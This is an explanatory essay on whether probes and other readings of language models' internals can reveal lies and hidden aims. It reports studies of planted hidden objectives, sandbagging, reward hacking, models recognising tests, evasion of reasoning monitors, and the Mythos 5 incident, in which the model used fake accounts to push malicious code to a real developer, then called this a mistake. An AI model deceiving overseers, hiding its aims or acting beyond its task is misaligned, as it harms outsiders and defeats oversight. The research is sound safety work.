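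Researchers can also take labels from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. A probe that passed the test might also only be detecting text about deceiving people, which anyone could find by reading the reasoning. Smith and colleagues expect the method to become less useful if models learn to plan without writing the plan down.

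Cooney and colleagues took a third approach, using 13 test models that deny a planted belief. The probes did badly on these models partly because of the threshold. The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores contained some signal that was lost at that threshold.

Training models to hide the user's gender seems to have made the follow-up probe less accurate. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the researchers gave an ordinary model written instructions to hide the gender, but much lower on models trained to hide it. The 2025 probe was near chance in both cases. The trained models learned from examples of models following written instructions, and a model that came to lie in some other way might have different internals.

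Smith and colleagues see some promise in models that carry out tasks, because their actions can contradict their statements. For instance, a coding model might alter a test so that its program passes, then report that the program works. But such behaviour could have many other explanations, including a habit that training happened to reward, and researchers would have to rule these out before calling it strategic.

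Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies could work on strategic ones, but they argue that without confirmed examples of strategic lies, nobody could show that it does. If a detector's reading were the only evidence against a model, the developer would then have little basis for an expensive decision such as withdrawing it from use.

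## Can the aim behind an answer be read, as well as the lie?

Even a perfect lie detector would show only that a model had said something it believed was false. If a car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a faulty car is safe, it might be obeying the dealer, trying to please the customer, or giving the kind of answer that training rewarded. The customer would want to know which, because each aim would lead the chatbot to mislead people about different things.

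A standard probe can't find an aim that nobody thought to look for, so an inspector needs a more open-ended description of what the model represents. Researchers can test whether a method provides that description by using it on a model with a planted aim.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of researchers trained the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden aim. Four teams then tried to find the aim without knowing what it was.

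The aim had to do with reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers as a human judge would, and developers then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents that presented these mistakes as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

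Haiku also began to exploit mistakes that it had only read about. The only link between the 52 behaviours was that Haiku had learned that reward models supposedly liked them, so the researchers concluded that it was aiming for high scores. This is strong behavioural evidence of an aim, but they could design the test only because they had planted that aim. Haiku was at first willing to admit that it was aiming for high scores, so they also trained it never to say so.

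The teams first explored the model freely. The researchers then told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams had a sample of the training data, and all three found the aim and the list of mistakes. The fourth team had no training data and only an ordinary user's access to the model, and it failed.

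When the teams asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they started its answer with what looked like private notes about what not to mention, it sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents that described the mistakes. They could then read the list of mistakes in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject.

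On the fastest team, one researcher succeeded in 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's activations. The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor the training data, so its failure alone doesn't show which it needed. But one successful team did not use a sparse autoencoder, and no team succeeded without the data, so the data probably mattered more. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It also notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

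### What the sparse autoencoder found

The individual numbers in an activation seldom correspond to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites the whole activation as a sum of directions, called features, from a long list that it learns during training. An activation from the middle of a recipe might come out like this:

activation ≈ 3.1 × (cooking) + 1.4 × (chocolate) + 0.8 × (reward-model mistakes)

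The multipliers measure how active each feature is. Training adjusts the list so that each sum comes close to the original activation while using only a few features. Researchers name the features after training by finding the texts that activate each one most strongly and working out what those texts have in common. A feature's name is therefore an interpretation and can be wrong.

The winning researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that became active. One feature was most active on training documents about reward models' mistakes. At first, the tool seemed to have uncovered information hidden in the model.

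The researchers later used the same sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query and doesn't need the audited model's internals. The search found the documents equally well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the feature may have responded to that subject rather than to anything the model represented about its own aims.

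The sparse autoencoder did better than the search at explaining a particular answer. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar training documents returned only other recipes. But the researchers found features related to reward models' mistakes that were active while the model wrote the recipe. They turned these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, because the model was relying on the state when it wrote the answer. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, unlike an inspector with a new model. Anthropic concluded that the work did not yet show whether such tools help with audits in practice.

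The researchers also uncovered the secret without inspecting the model's internals. They had it write both sides of a conversation, and in the user's voice it eventually asked a question that pointed directly to the reason for its behaviour. The model had been trained to keep the secret only as the assistant, and that training apparently did not carry over when it wrote as the user.

### Turning activations into sentences

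A sparse autoencoder gives an inspector a list of concepts, and the inspector has to guess how they fit together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that produces whole sentences. Anthropic's researchers built it from two copies of the model they wanted to inspect, and it works in four steps:

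1. The researchers run the original model on a text and save the activation for one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in its instructions and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to compute the original activation from them.
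4. The researchers measure how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and they reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Nobody has to label the activation with its meaning. If the verbaliser leaves out something important, such as that the text is a poem, the reconstructor tends to make a larger error and the verbaliser gets a smaller reward. But the two copies could also reduce the error by developing a code that no human could read. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of texts, and later penalise the verbaliser for writing too differently from how it did before.

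They score the result by comparing its error with that of a very simple method, which guesses the average activation every time:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations gave an error of 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The tool typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training.

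At those scores, the reconstruction misses between 20% and 40% of the variation in the activations, and the missing part could include information about an aim. A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. The reconstructor can learn to ignore a false detail, in which case including that detail doesn't lower the verbaliser's score.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions captured anything the model used. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers then edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation.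 With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense, but the result is evidence that the model had been planning its rhyme.

### False details

The description of the rabbit poem also quoted a request to fix a poem and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the text. In another of the researchers' examples, a text mentions a dynasty and the description names a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right even when the specifics are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions mainly for repeated themes.

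That advice helps less with motives. A description might be right that the theme is deception but wrong about who is deceiving whom. An inspector can catch an invented king by reading the text, but has no similar way to check a statement about the model's motives.

Sometimes a description leads researchers to other evidence that confirms it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

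Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game, using AI agents as auditors. Agents that could read the descriptions were more successful at finding the cause of the model's behaviour than agents with other tools. They could succeed even without the training data, which no team had managed in the original game. The researchers hadn't trained the verbaliser or the reconstructor on that data either.

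This is the best evidence so far that reading a model's internals can reveal an aim. However, it comes from one planted aim, which the model had learned from documents that stated it explicitly. A model that developed an aim because its training happened to reward certain behaviour might have no such explicit knowledge that could appear in a description of its internals.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

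A model that behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested has a different aim from one that would behave well anyway. A model has what researchers call evaluation awareness when it represents that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. Anyone with the transcript can see the model's suspicion if the model writes about it, but otherwise they need another method.

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its researchers used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but hadn't said so. In some of the resulting descriptions, the model appeared to believe this. The researchers had no record of what the model believed, so they tested the method indirectly. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the text came from an evaluation than when it came from real users, and less often when the researchers rewrote evaluations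 to be more realistic.

Both results would be expected if the method works. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, and it may recognise a test from what the activation reveals about the text. It could then write that the model suspects a test even if the model had represented only the features that make the text look like one. Making the text more or less realistic wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it changes the evidence available to both the model and the verbaliser. A better check would be to edit the suspicion out of the activation, as the researchers did with the rabbit, and see whether the model behaves differently.

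Readings can also cast doubt on a purpose that a model states. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, inserted code that gave it permission to edit something it wasn't supposed to have access to. The model then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. The researchers found active representations of concealment and strategic manipulation, and the verbaliser described the action as "cleanup to avoid detection". Nobody had planted this aim, so there was no known answer to check the reading against. But the model's actions support it, since the model had removed the traces of an unauthorised change. Anthropic said such cover-ups were extremely rare.

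### A real case: Mythos 5 and the software developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave several models a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left the internet connected and turned off the safeguards that usually block hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions across all the models' 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

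XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the target system was getting software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project run by a developer outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When a reviewer pointed out the problem, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. The developer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

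Mythos 5 had clearly deceived the people it wrote to, and no lie detector was needed to see that, but it was unclear whether it thought they were real. In its written reasoning it called them "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. It might have made a sincere mistake, or it might have known they were real and written an excuse. Or, like Goldman's sincere but biased witness, it might have come to believe they were simulated because that allowed it to carry on. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

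The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. The institute's researchers had transcripts of the runs, including all of the model's written reasoning, and could run the model again under altered conditions, but they lacked information about its training. Their main conclusions rest on what the model did, what it wrote and how it answered questions, not on its activations. Anthropic, as the developer, could also examine the activations and the training. It had done both in a September assessment of a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public software library for the programming language Python.

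### What the replays showed

When a model's earlier work on a long task exceeds the amount of text it can process, the model writes a summary and continues from that. In the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to rerun the incident. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it about the developer.

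With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would do real harm.

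The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary, so we cannot conclude from the answers that Mythos 5 knew the developer was real and attacked anyway. A direct question may lead a model to work out something it would not have considered during the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave acceptably may have worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions.

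The researchers' evidence of a motive is the pattern in the model's errors. Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also have these files, so the file is about as likely to appear with a human developer as with an AI agent. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each model used them. All those they observed favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the developer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

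Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think it probably served the aim of completing the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse. As with the company-sponsored drug studies, a one-sided pattern is good evidence of bias but can't show whether the model believed its own conclusions.

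### What the activations added

Comparing a model's statements with its internal state could in principle answer that question. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that analyses of Mythos 5's activations "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements might have been inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. In its summary of the three incidents it had studied in depth, Anthropic also used "weakly" to describe similar evidence that a different, unreleased research model had rationalised what it saw so that it could continue its task.

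Most of Anthropic's case against Mythos 5 in September rested on replays and questions. Researchers showed new copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding transcript, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. In the replays, clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

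On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The model's written reasoning also misled a new monitor that Anthropic tried on the Python incident. The monitor accepted the argument that the environment was simulated and did not flag the attack.

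The two organisations therefore agree that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task, and both base this mainly on its behaviour and written reasoning. The activations are relevant to whether it was also insincere, but the evidence for that is much weaker and comes from a different incident.

### Why did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Anthropic and the institute agree that the newer models behaved better but explain this differently.

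XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic attributes part of the change to improved training. In an experiment in the company's September assessment, training a model on more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced its biased reasoning on an evaluation it had not trained on. This is better evidence than a comparison between successive models, which differ in many ways. But practising on similar exercises might also have made the model better at recognising that the evaluation was a test.

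The institute's researchers say they cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote that its behaviour might be being tested, but when asked afterwards, it identified this purpose 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often. Training and test recognition could each partly explain the good behaviour, and the institute doesn't claim that training made no difference.

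A model can also look worse than it is when it suspects that its situation isn't real. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. They were, and the model might have been more careful if it had thought real people were involved. The researchers still count the attacks as violations because the targets were outside its assigned task.

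Written reasoning can reveal different motives behind the same behaviour. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. An observer who saw only the results would have judged the two equally safe, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were removed. This inference holds only if the models wrote their real reasons, which the institute's researchers acknowledge they had no clear way to verify.

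Activations could help decide between the two explanations for the newer models' improvement. An inspector could look for runs in which neither the written reasoning nor the activations showed any suspicion of a test. If the newer models still refused to attack in those runs, that would support better training as the explanation. The inspector could also weaken the suspicion in the activations, check that this didn't make the model more reckless in general, and then see whether the attacks returned.

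## Does a reading add to what behaviour already shows?

Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5's internals weakly supported a suspicion that the model's behaviour had already raised. A reading that agrees with behaviour adds evidence if it supports the suspicion independently. But a detector may be responding to the same wording that made a reader of the transcript suspicious, in which case that reader learns nothing new from its output.

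### When does a reading count as new evidence?

Goldman raised this problem about a guru's disciples, whose agreement adds nothing because they would agree whether or not the guru was right. A second expert's opinion counts as further support only if they reached it in a way that could have exposed a mistake by the first. Two people who saw a crime from different places meet this condition. So does a scientist who checks a colleague's argument for objections the colleague never considered.

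The same condition applies to readings. Let M be the hypothesis that a model has a hidden motive, b the behaviour an observer already knows about, and r the reading. For that observer, the force of the reading is this likelihood ratio:

P(r | M, b) / P(r | not M, b)

Suppose an inspector has 800 transcripts that look innocent, and a hidden motive lies behind 40 of them. A detector flags 30% of those 40 and 10% of the other 760, a likelihood ratio of 3. It produces 12 correct flags and 76 false ones, so a flag raises the probability of a hidden motive from 5% to about 14%. That is weak evidence, but the inspector could not have got it by rereading the transcripts.

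A second detector responds only to suspicious wording. It flags 90% of the 200 suspicious-looking transcripts and 5% of the innocent-looking ones, whether or not there is a hidden motive, so its ratio is 1 in both groups. But half of the suspicious-looking transcripts do have a hidden motive, and across all 1,000 transcripts the detector flags 66% of those with a hidden motive and 15% of the rest, a ratio of about 4.4. A detector can therefore score well overall and be useless to anyone who has read the text, although it could still save time for someone who hasn't.

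The ratio also depends on what the observer already knows. A reading may add a lot for someone who has seen only a model's final answer, but little for someone who has also read its written reasoning and asked it follow-up questions.

A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it processes. Anything a reading adds to a transcript must therefore come from the weights, or from text the observer can't see, such as a company's confidential instructions. This suggests an experiment in which two models with different weights give the same answer but only one is lying.

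### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, ran this experiment at the research organisation FAR.AI. They used two test models with planted goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one of them had it. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so nobody could have told the lies from the honest denials by reading them. Their probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, a likelihood ratio of about 31. A probe that relied only on the text would have flagged both equally often.

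The probe was trained on about 153,000 transcripts in which the conversation or common knowledge shows whether a statement is false. For example, a model gives a wrong answer and then says it answered accurately. Nobody therefore had to work out a particular model's private beliefs to create the training examples, but the probe still detected lies about hidden goals.

Seven of the eight test models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly on them. The new probes had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

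Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model themselves. When its instructions say the user is a business customer, it steers conversations about renting computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies doing so. With users of the free service, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a false positive rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, the same as the false positive rate, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 1. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users may believe it has no such goal. An inspector who examined the model only as a free user would learn nothing from the probe about how it treats businesses.

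The researchers kept only the lies that a monitor had detected from the model's written reasoning, and they hid that reasoning from the probe. The ratio of 31 therefore applies to someone who sees only the denial. The experiment can't show how much the probe would add for someone who also had the reasoning, or whether it would catch a lie that the reasoning didn't reveal.

The other limit is that a simpler method worked about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". A lying model may still be more likely to say "yes", but give "no" a higher probability than an honest model would. Across the eight models, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. It doesn't require the model's activations, but it does require the probabilities of its possible replies, which most users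 never see. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this an "elicitation confounder", meaning that an apparent benefit of looking inside a model may come from asking it a better question.

The FAR.AI team also tested models whose false statements came from their developers' ordinary training. They asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which answers were deceptive. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Claude could judge these answers from the text, so the readings added little for anyone who could consult Claude. They would matter more to someone whose only available monitors were censored in the same way. That person is like Goldman's novice whose experts all share a bias, and a reading would give them a comparison that a second opinion could not.

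### Text monitors with and without readings

An inspector can have another language model read the transcript, then compare how well that monitor does with and without the readings. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* calls the difference the "black-to-white boost" and reports that access to internals has helped less than researchers hoped wherever the transcript is already enough to determine the answer.

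A contest in July 2026 gave a rough measure of this boost. EleutherAI, a research group, was one of 19 teams that built lie detectors for three families of models. Its text-only method used a small language model as a judge, which answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's answer, then broke the suspect's answer into separate claims and decided whether it was honest or deceptive. This method had an average AUROC of 0.926, which rose to 0.945 when the group added readings for the contest's white-box track. The team that overtook it on the last day gained about as much from readings, going from roughly 0.95 to 0.97.

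Activations may have contributed little even to this small gain. EleutherAI added two signals in its white-box method. For every transcript, it asked the suspect model to assess its own answer and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It used a probe on the activations only when the transcript involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check. The added signals also made the results slightly worse for one model on one of the two question sets.

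The contest suited text monitors because most of the lies were about facts that the judge could check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI doubts that a judge weaker than the suspect will do as well when a lie concerns a difficult judgement or a new result. It also warns that a model can mislead without making a false claim by leaving things out of a long report, and researchers find such omissions hard even to label. A probe for false statements could miss them too.

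*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of detecting lies by the small open model Gemma 2 9B, which was prompted to conceal answers it knew. One detector worked from outside, using only the probabilities of the model's possible answers, and the other used its activations. The experimenters grouped the model's wrong answers by how much probability it had given them. As the model lied more confidently, the outside detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the other's stayed near 0.95. Reading the activations therefore helped a good deal with the most confident lies but added almost nothing for the least confident ones. This result comes from one model lying under instruction, and the outside detector did not check whether the answers were true.

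Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared probes with text monitors on longer tasks. They gave AI agents an ordinary job on a computer and, in some runs, secretly told them to complete a second job that was harmful or unauthorised. The monitors saw the agents' actions but not their instructions or written reasoning. On two collections of such tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors. The difference was larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, for one agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the secret job began than a monitor based on the open model Kimi K3.

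These results show that a probe can replace a text monitor at a much lower cost, but they don't measure what a probe adds to one. A probe may beat a monitor by picking up something in the text that a better reader would have noticed. The strongest readers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, didn't get a fair test because their providers blocked many of the requests. FAR.AI also had a position to defend, because in March its deception team had argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that internals were a more promising path than monitoring text.

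Readings have done less well in open-ended searches. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The best black-box tools found more on it than the white-box ones. Anthropic found the opposite when its agents used natural language autoencoders to look for the aim it had planted in a model, so the result may depend on the tool and on how researchers trained the test model.

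### Can probes catch cheating that written reasoning hides?

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) compares probes with monitors that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three sets of tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

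The researchers used simple, made-up programming examples to find a direction that accompanied cheating. They then looked for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither passage resembles the training examples, so the direction probably represents something more general than a bad programming habit.

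Goodfire reports that probes caught cheating that the reasoning monitors missed. This is close to the evidence the likelihood-ratio test requires, because the monitors had already taken the written reasoning into account. But extra catches alone can't show that the ratio is above 1. If half the runs the monitors pass involve cheating, a detector that flags runs at random will catch some of it and be right half the time. The probes add evidence only if, among the runs the monitors passed, the probes flag a larger share of the cheating runs than of the honest ones.

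Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it benefits if people believe that such tools work. This interest is no reason to dismiss the finding, but Goldman would want a novice to take it into account. The title's claim that models "know" they are cheating also goes further than the experiment. A model can represent the idea of gaming a test without representing that it is gaming one itself. Even if it recognises that it is cheating, it may want a high score for its own sake, or it may only have picked up a habit that training rewarded.

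### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Written reasoning sets a high standard for readings to beat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers, and better still when the model reasoned at greater length. To solve a hard problem, a model may need to write down its intermediate steps, and those steps can reveal what it is trying to do.

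Researchers from several AI organisations nevertheless warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this source of evidence might not last. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than the previous model's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's fuller report, which makes clear that this was not just because Astra misbehaved less. Its reasoning also revealed less about the misbehaviour that occurred.

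When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall. The company concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond written reasoning.

If a model's written reasoning revealed fewer hidden motives, a reading would have more left to find. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of 1,000 runs have a hidden motive and the written reasoning reveals 80 of them with no false alarms. Of the 920 runs that still look innocent, 20 (about 2%) have a hidden motive. If the reasoning reveals only 40, then 960 runs still look innocent, and 60 of them (about 6%) have a hidden motive. A detector that works on the remaining cases would have three times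 as many to find. It wouldn't be any more accurate, though, and a model that writes less about its aims may also represent them differently.

The reasoning must also reach a monitor that can use it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three requirements: the monitor must be capable enough, must not collude with the model, and must not be misled by biased reasoning. Anthropic's monitor failed the third requirement when it accepted Mythos 5's argument that the model's surroundings were simulated. The transcript was complete, but the monitor misjudged it, so a reading of the activations might have helped.

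Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute. They judged written reasoning the most informative signal available, but under considerable pressure. They thought white-box methods were a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, although developers had begun to use simple probes in some products. *Telling FIBS*, which appeared five months later, strengthens the case for probes but doesn't show that they could replace written reasoning.

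### Evidence that the source does not control

A reading may also be new in that the model doesn't choose which of its activations an inspector records or how a probe weights them. Speakers do choose their words, and a coached witness can learn to sound well informed. Goldman notes that this kind of polish is a poor guide to expertise. A model also produces its own written reasoning, and Astra's results suggest that models are getting better at controlling it.

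In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, builds much of his argument on this difference. He compares questioning a model about deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be somewhat useful, but nobody should rely on them. Ordinary training may also reward a model for appearing well behaved, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence. Amodei wants developers to treat readings like a hidden exam, which stays informative only while nobody teaches to it. Training a model against a detector can teach the model to conceal what it detects. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training on readings, and not to consult them too often when deciding how to change a model's training.

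A reading can be outside the model's control and still be uninformative. The detector that responds only to suspicious wording may be one the model can't control at all, and still have a ratio of 1 for anyone who has read the text. Control affects whether a ratio measured in an experiment will still be accurate later. Polygraph examiners have this problem too, because people can learn to alter their reactions.

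In one case, changing a model's activations revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had not shown. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of them, but it was very good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

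The rise suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it detected the tests, unless the same change would have made a well-behaved model misbehave just as often. An inspector can check by making changes of equal size that are unrelated to tests. If those also produced misbehaviour in 8% of cases, the ratio would be 1.

### Is a reading a direct view of a motive?

Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan of AI models that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argued in 2025 that people still disagreed about these dangers partly because nobody could "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. He expected reliable scans within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027.

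The readings distinguished the two models that gave the same denial, which supports part of Amodei's case. But reliable detection needs a much higher ratio than useful evidence does. If hidden goals were rare, most flags with a ratio of 31 would still be wrong. Amodei's comparison with terrorists also understates what can be learned without inspecting a model's internals. A model's answers are only one kind of behaviour, and investigators learned most of what they know about Mythos 5 by rerunning it under altered conditions.

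Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and once shared this hope, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that people who rightly doubt a model's behaviour often don't apply the same doubt to readings. Current tools lose information, and models store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. Proving that a model contains no deception is also very difficult, because an inspector may have missed it. Black-box methods can improve too, for instance by asking many copies of a model the same question and looking for inconsistencies.

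Nanda still wants to include readings in a set of imperfect safeguards, because they can provide a "de-correlated signal". His reason amounts to the likelihood-ratio test. Suppose a text monitor and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive runs. If their misses are independent, only 4% of these runs escape both, but if they miss the same runs, 20% do. Using both also produces more false alarms unless the inspector raises the thresholds. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes", which is consistent with his view, since a method can be worth using without being reliable enough to depend on. The 2026 experiments fit this position better than they fit the hope of a dependable scan.

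A more basic objection is that no reading shows a motive directly. A probe produces a number, and an inspector must infer from it what the model represents, and then why it acted. The test model that deliberately does badly at mathematics shows how uncertain the first inference can be. The probe hardly distinguished this model's denials from honest ones. The probe might have missed the lies, or the model might not have believed that it had this aim when the researchers asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to use other evidence to decide what the reading meant. They favour the second explanation, partly because the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming.

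This objection is correct, but readings can still be useful. Goldman's novice also has to infer an expert's competence from how the expert argues, and that inference can be reasonable. A reading passes the likelihood-ratio test if it is more probable when the motive is present than when it is absent, given everything else the observer knows. A fairly indirect reading can therefore pass, while one that seems to display a thought in plain English can fail if the tool composed the sentence from clues in the transcript.

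The second step, from what a model represents to why it acted, is easier when the model lies about its aim. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their probe to detect statements that a model believes are false, whatever its reason for making them. If a model denies that it favours Bird Labs and the probe correctly flags the denial, the inspector learns something about its aim as well as its honesty. But the inspector would first have to think to ask about Bird Labs.

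## Who can inspect a model's internals?

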